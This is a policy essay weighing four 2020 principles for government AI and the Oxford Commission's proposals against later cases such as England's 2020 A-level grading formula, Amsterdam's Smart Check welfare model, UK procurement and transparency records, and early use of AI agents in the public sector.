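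Others have since said much the same about government. ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, argued that ethical principles can change what councils do if they are tied to forms, templates, review procedures and named responsibilities, but that more principles without such tools can add to councils' burden. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also identifies four principles that have made it into legislation: fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. The objection is therefore best read as applying to principles on their own.

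The commissioners seem to have agreed. In the foreword to their report, they wrote that they had sought to "move past" developing principles, of which there were "already many lists", and to offer concrete policy and organisational proposals. The report still includes a chapter of principles, which fits slightly awkwardly with that aim, but its three recommendations go further than the 2020 paper.

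The most ambitious recommendation is to create two international bodies. One would be scientific, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. It would turn the four principles into a research programme, gathering evidence on how inclusively AI was designed, how well it was procured and implemented, and how it affected the people it was meant to serve. It would also evaluate member states' policies and help governments with few experts of their own.

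The other would be an arbitral body, a private tribunal whose rulings the parties agree in advance to accept. It would settle disputes such as those over intellectual property or the consequences of a public agency's use of AI. Governments would waive their immunity from lawsuits, and companies would give up appeals. Courts could then enforce the rulings under the 1958 New York Convention on arbitration, which had 168 member countries.

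The tribunal is the Commission's most direct answer to the complaint about enforcement, but it would bind only those who opted in. The commissioners expected both sides to value quick and consistent rulings, but a supplier with more power than its customers might prefer to keep things as they are. The commissioners also listed the "subjects" of AI systems among the possible parties to a dispute, but did not explain how a subject such as a benefits claimant would bring a case or pay for one.

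The second recommendation is for national governments to train their public servants and give them toolkits. The Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance accepted that training takes time and suggested simple decision aids in the meantime. It also proposed that public agencies lead on design, procurement and implementation, while third parties handle accountability and certification under public guidelines. This partly settles who should act, which the 2020 paper had left unclear. But the report doesn't contain a toolkit, so officials who needed one in December 2021 had to look elsewhere.

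The third recommendation, on public trust, is that governments should disclose where they use AI, run education campaigns, and support a certification scheme that continually checks AI systems and records those found inadequate. The commissioners had some reason to worry about trust. In the survey data behind their attitudes paper, 47% of people in North America and 43% in Europe thought AI would be harmful, compared with 11% in East Asia.

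Disclosure and certification would give people grounds for trust. The publicity campaigns are harder to defend, because the commissioners wanted substantial budgets for highlighting "benevolent uses" of AI. But they added that campaigns should address valid concerns, and that trust is desirable only when systems deserve it. A government should have certification in place before it pays for the advertising.

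### What became of the proposals

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Political and civic action needed to ensure good governance* (2021), the press release for the final report, announced translations into five languages and listed three immediate steps: a study of what the two bodies would cost, consultation with existing agencies, and discussions at international events. The report did not name an organisation to carry out the cost study, and the Commission's work was ending. For the discussions, the commissioners had in mind the UN's Summit of the Future, which they expected in September 2023 but which took place a year later.

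In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established a body similar to the scientific body the Commission proposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and was set up to assess research on the technology's opportunities, risks and impacts. As in the Commission's proposal, international experts review evidence for governments. But the panel covers civilian AI in general, while the Commission wanted a body dedicated to public services that would also judge governments' policies and supply evidence for certification.

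Dame Wendy Hall, an Oxford commissioner, joined the UN's advisory body on AI in 2023 (Hawes and Hall 2024). In its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, that body made a complaint similar to the Oxford commissioners', that the world had no shortage of AI principles, and added that none of the existing frameworks was truly global. Neither Hall's membership nor the similar complaint shows that the Commission influenced the UN. The idea of an international panel on AI was already in circulation, since France and Canada had announced plans for one, also inspired by the IPCC, in December 2018.

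No equivalent of the paper's proposed arbitral body appears to exist. An agency in a dispute with its AI supplier still relies on its contract and the ordinary courts, or on any arbitration the contract provides for.

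## Has later experience in government borne the principles out?

No government seems to have adopted the four principles, so the 2020 paper did not cause governments' later successes or failures with AI. Their experience is still useful for testing the paper's ideas, because some agencies followed very similar advice and others ran into the problems Neudert and Howard had predicted.

### The A-level grades of August 2020

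The first test came within three weeks of the paper's publication. England had cancelled its summer exams because of COVID-19, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, needed another way to award A-levels, the qualifications that decide most university places. Teachers submitted the grade they expected each pupil would have achieved and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual largely set the teachers' grades aside. It calculated how many of each grade a school should get from the school's results in the previous three years, adjusted for the current pupils' earlier exam results, and gave the grades out in rank order. A school's top-ranked chemistry pupil was therefore unlikely to get an A if nobody there had recently earned one in the subject.

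Ofqual did this because teachers' predictions were generous overall, and it wanted grades to be comparable with those of other years. When results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than those teachers had submitted. Very small classes mostly kept their teachers' grades, which helped private schools, which have more of them. After four days of protests, the government and Ofqual dropped the formula. Pupils received their teachers' grades unless the formula had given them higher ones.

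Ofqual had followed the principles in part. It had consulted the public in April, compared results by characteristics such as sex and ethnicity, and published a long technical account. The formula wasn't machine learning or a black box. But the technical account came out on the same day as the grades, so outsiders couldn't examine the full method beforehand. The process also gave teachers no way to correct an implausible grade, which is a failure of purposeful implementation, and pupils could appeal only through their school.

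Ofqual's grading formula hurt strong pupils at schools with weak records the most. Anti-discrimination law doesn't protect such a group, so the case closely fits one of the paper's predictions. It provides little evidence about procurement, since Ofqual developed the formula instead of buying it.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam was much more careful. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation, and hoped to save €2.4 million a year. Journalists obtained the model and reported on it in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city chose a type of model that people can inspect and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and likely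 proxies such as postcodes.

The first version was still biased by the city's own definition of fairness, which compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, it wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of Dutch ones. But 39.6% of the flags on Dutch applicants were mistaken, against 33.3% of those on non-Dutch applicants, so by another reasonable definition the model was biased against the Dutch. The two definitions conflict in much the same way for the hypothetical council's fraud tool.

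The team corrected the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, for example, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities. This nearly closed the gap. But when the city ran the model on almost 1,600 live applications in 2023, bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. Lighthouse Reports also found that the correction for nationality had widened the gap between parents and other applicants.

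Nobody has fully explained the reversal. The model may have flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Chance could also have contributed, since there were so few applications in each group.

Accounts of the pilot differ. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased and that the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding problems. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The city couldn't rule out discrimination, and the alderman in charge stopped the project in November 2023. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

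Inclusive design therefore doesn't guarantee a fair system, even when an agency takes it seriously. But the city found the problem because it kept measuring, which supports the fourth principle. It had also tested its caseworkers and found that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Neudert and Howard had complained that such comparisons between people and machines were scarce. This one makes the city's decision to go back to the caseworkers less reassuring.

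The people the model would assess also had a say. A council of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop variables such as age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the project, arguing that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead. Neudert and Howard want a wider range of people involved in design, but they don't say what an agency should do when those people oppose the project itself.

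### Can informed buyers protect the public?

Neudert and Howard's worry about buyers has held up well, though for a different reason. In 2020 they complained that there was too little guidance. Researchers for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Buying AI* (2024) reviewed 16 pieces of guidance, legislation and policy relevant to English councils. They found plenty of guidance, but no clear account of how to buy AI in the public interest. The documents used more than 50 terms for benefits to society, 14 of them related to fairness, and offered little practical help with tasks such as asking a supplier for access to data for testing. The researchers didn't study purchases, so their review doesn't show whether the confusing guidance led councils to buy badly.

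Central government was also short of skills. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by the MPs who examine public spending, cites a survey in which 70% of government bodies said that difficulty recruiting and keeping staff with AI skills was a barrier. About half of the digital and data jobs that the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. Suppliers, charities and academics told the committee that a few large companies dominated the market, and some warned that agencies could become locked in to one supplier.

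The committee asked the government to explain publicly how its new framework for buying AI would give the people making these decisions the right skills. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), a summary of the government's May 2026 update, reports that most deadlines for acting on the committee's report had moved from early 2026 to the autumn or later.

Albert Sanchez-Graells thinks better-informed buyers wouldn't be enough. In *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI*, a University of Bristol briefing on the UK's March 2023 regulatory plans, he argued that the government was leaving public buyers to regulate AI through their contracts. They lack the skills to do this, and relying on consultants adds further risks. They also have a conflict of interest, because the agency that should protect citizens from a tool is the one that wants to use it.

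Sanchez-Graells also considers contracts poorly suited to the job. Buyers struggle to specify what they need from complex technology, procurement law limits how prescriptive they can be, and there is no accepted way to measure qualities such as explainability. If buyers rely on industry's own standards instead, suppliers write the rules. He wants an independent authority to certify standards and license AI before a public body can use it.

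The conflict of interest is the biggest problem here for the second principle, because a council that has to cut costs may buy a fraud tool it knows is weak. Neudert and Howard treat bad purchases mainly as a problem of knowledge that training would do much to solve.

A defender of the principles could answer that Neudert and Howard also suggested external audits, so buyers were never the only safeguard, and that the Commission proposed third-party certification in 2021. A licensing authority would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts. It might also approve a tool without knowing whether it suited a particular borough's data, which was much of the problem in the London housing pilot that Vogl described. These are fair points, but they show only that a licence can't replace an informed buyer, which Sanchez-Graells could accept. The second principle still has no remedy for an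 agency that doesn't want to examine a tool closely.

### Staff who don't wait, and agents that don't stop

Purposeful implementation assumes that an agency decides where to use AI. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, found that staff often decide before the agency does. They interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and people from the charity sector in mid-2025, and looked most closely at services for children with special educational needs. Interviewees described council staff secretly using ChatGPT and pasting in sensitive case notes. One put the number of users at well over a thousand a month. Another said the policy on responsible use was full of jargon and "buried somewhere".

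An agency that applies the four principles only to its official projects will miss this use, because nobody has bought or formally introduced the tool. A ban might not help much either. Several interviewees thought inaction was the bigger risk, since staff improvise when their employer is slow to offer a safe alternative. This supports the 2020 paper's warning against delay, though interviews with 17 people, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, can't show how common the problem is.

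The study also gives an example of why a person should check the output. A social worker used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, and the summary said something completely different from the original. She noticed because she read the summary. If she hadn't, the interviewee said, the client might have got the wrong care plan.

Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues report in *Governing with AI* (2026) that Spanish police followed an algorithm's risk score in 95% of cases of gender-based violence. This suggests that a rule requiring human review may change few decisions. It doesn't prove that officers trusted the score blindly, because a good score would often match their own judgement.

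The idea is harder to apply to AI agents. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes systems that plan their own steps and use other software to reach a goal, within limits, with a person setting both. Neudert and Howard's examples, such as software that ranks emergency calls, mostly produce one result at a time for somebody to check. An agent handling a benefit claim might request documents, search several databases and draft a decision. If it looked up the wrong person, the officer reviewing the draft might see only that it looked sensible.

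Organisations that use AI agents have so far restricted them fairly tightly. The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) draws on interviews with organisations in several regions and sectors. According to a Korean summary, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), none of the 25 organisations reported giving agents unlimited autonomy. They usually limited the agents' tasks and required human approval for irreversible actions, such as making payments or deleting data. The researchers had approached 74 organisations, and the more cautious ones may have been more willing to talk.

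Asking whether an action can be reversed partly answers Neudert and Howard's question about when AI may act alone, and Canada's impact levels also consider whether harm is reversible. This test works less well for benefits. If an AI agent wrongly delays a payment, an official can reverse the decision, but by then the claimant may have missed the rent.

### Transparency records and their gaps

The UK has made progress on one part of persistent accountability. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish how and why they use algorithmic tools. All departments and arm's-length bodies have had to comply since February 2024, as a minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). By January 2025 public bodies had published only 33 records, which the Public Accounts Committee criticised. The total rose to 59 by May, according to the government's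 blog post *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard ATRS mandatory across government* (2025), and later to 125, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* on the OECD's website.

The government also met a target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool that its departments had identified by March of that year. This doesn't make the records complete, because the target left out the public bodies attached to departments and any tool that a department had overlooked or introduced since March. In February 2026 a minister still described the rollout as phased, in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The requirement also doesn't extend to councils, which deliver most public services.

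Records can also go out of date. Amsterdam's Algorithm Register records Smart Check under the name *Researchworthiness* and correctly marks it as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists more equal treatment and better accuracy among the model's advantages and omits the pilot's results. A resident who relied on it would get a rather favourable impression of the tool.

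The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free speech, wants stronger duties. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a policy paper for the group, proposed impact assessments before deployment, periodic audits, compulsory incident reporting and an independent regulator. Permission to use high-risk systems would expire under sunset clauses, and agencies would need fresh authorisation before using a system for a new purpose.

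These proposals come from a campaign group, and small councils might struggle with the paperwork. But the proposals are more definite than the 2020 paper's call for regular evaluation. A sunset clause requires an agency to justify keeping a system, which under the paper's scheme would continue until somebody found a reason to stop it. Incident reporting would also let other councils learn from cases like the Copilot summary. Lyu and colleagues heard that near misses rarely come up when councils discuss how AI is performing.

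In a foreword to the Open Rights Group's paper, the MP Allison Gardner argues that audits would help avoid another episode like the A-level results. The audits would have to happen before release, since the A-level formula did most of its harm on the first day.

### Four actions from 2026

Eight experts met in Rome in December 2025 and produced *Governing with AI*, a policy brief with its own list of four principles. The brief gives recommendations with examples, much like the 2020 paper, and doesn't test whether the recommendations work.

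| Action proposed by Régis and colleagues | Closest 2020 principle | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign services around real problems before using AI | Purposeful implementation | Fixing the process first, with public servants as co-designers |
| Build capacity | Informed procurement; purposeful implementation | A support team that helps agencies recalibrate or withdraw systems |
| Rebalance power with vendors | Informed procurement | Governments buying together and keeping the ability to switch suppliers |
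| Anchor trust in transparency, accountability, oversight and resilience | Persistent accountability | Formal ways to object, protection for whistleblowers, plans for breakdowns |

Both lists include training, transparency and the problem of black-box systems. The biggest change is in the view of suppliers. Régis and colleagues argue that even an informed buyer can be too weak to change a contract, so they suggest that governments negotiate together, as they have for vaccines, to secure audit rights and information about training data. Officials had suggested combined orders to Ramizo in 2021, but the brief extends the idea across borders.

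The brief also gives more attention to the people affected by AI decisions, whom the 2020 paper left out of its tiers of explanation. Only 35 countries have frameworks for redress when a government's AI system harms somebody. The brief cites the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, where people who formally object to an automated decision can have it returned to a human without being put at a disadvantage. It also recommends that governments prepare for breakdowns, a subject the four principles don't cover. In 2025 a fire at a South Korean data centre disabled 647 government systems, and citizens lost some essential services for weeks.

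Inclusive design is the only 2020 principle without a close counterpart in the work of Régis and colleagues. They mention bias as a danger and want users and public servants to help shape projects, but say little about flawed data or how to test whether a system treats groups fairly. That looks like a mistake given what happened in Amsterdam.
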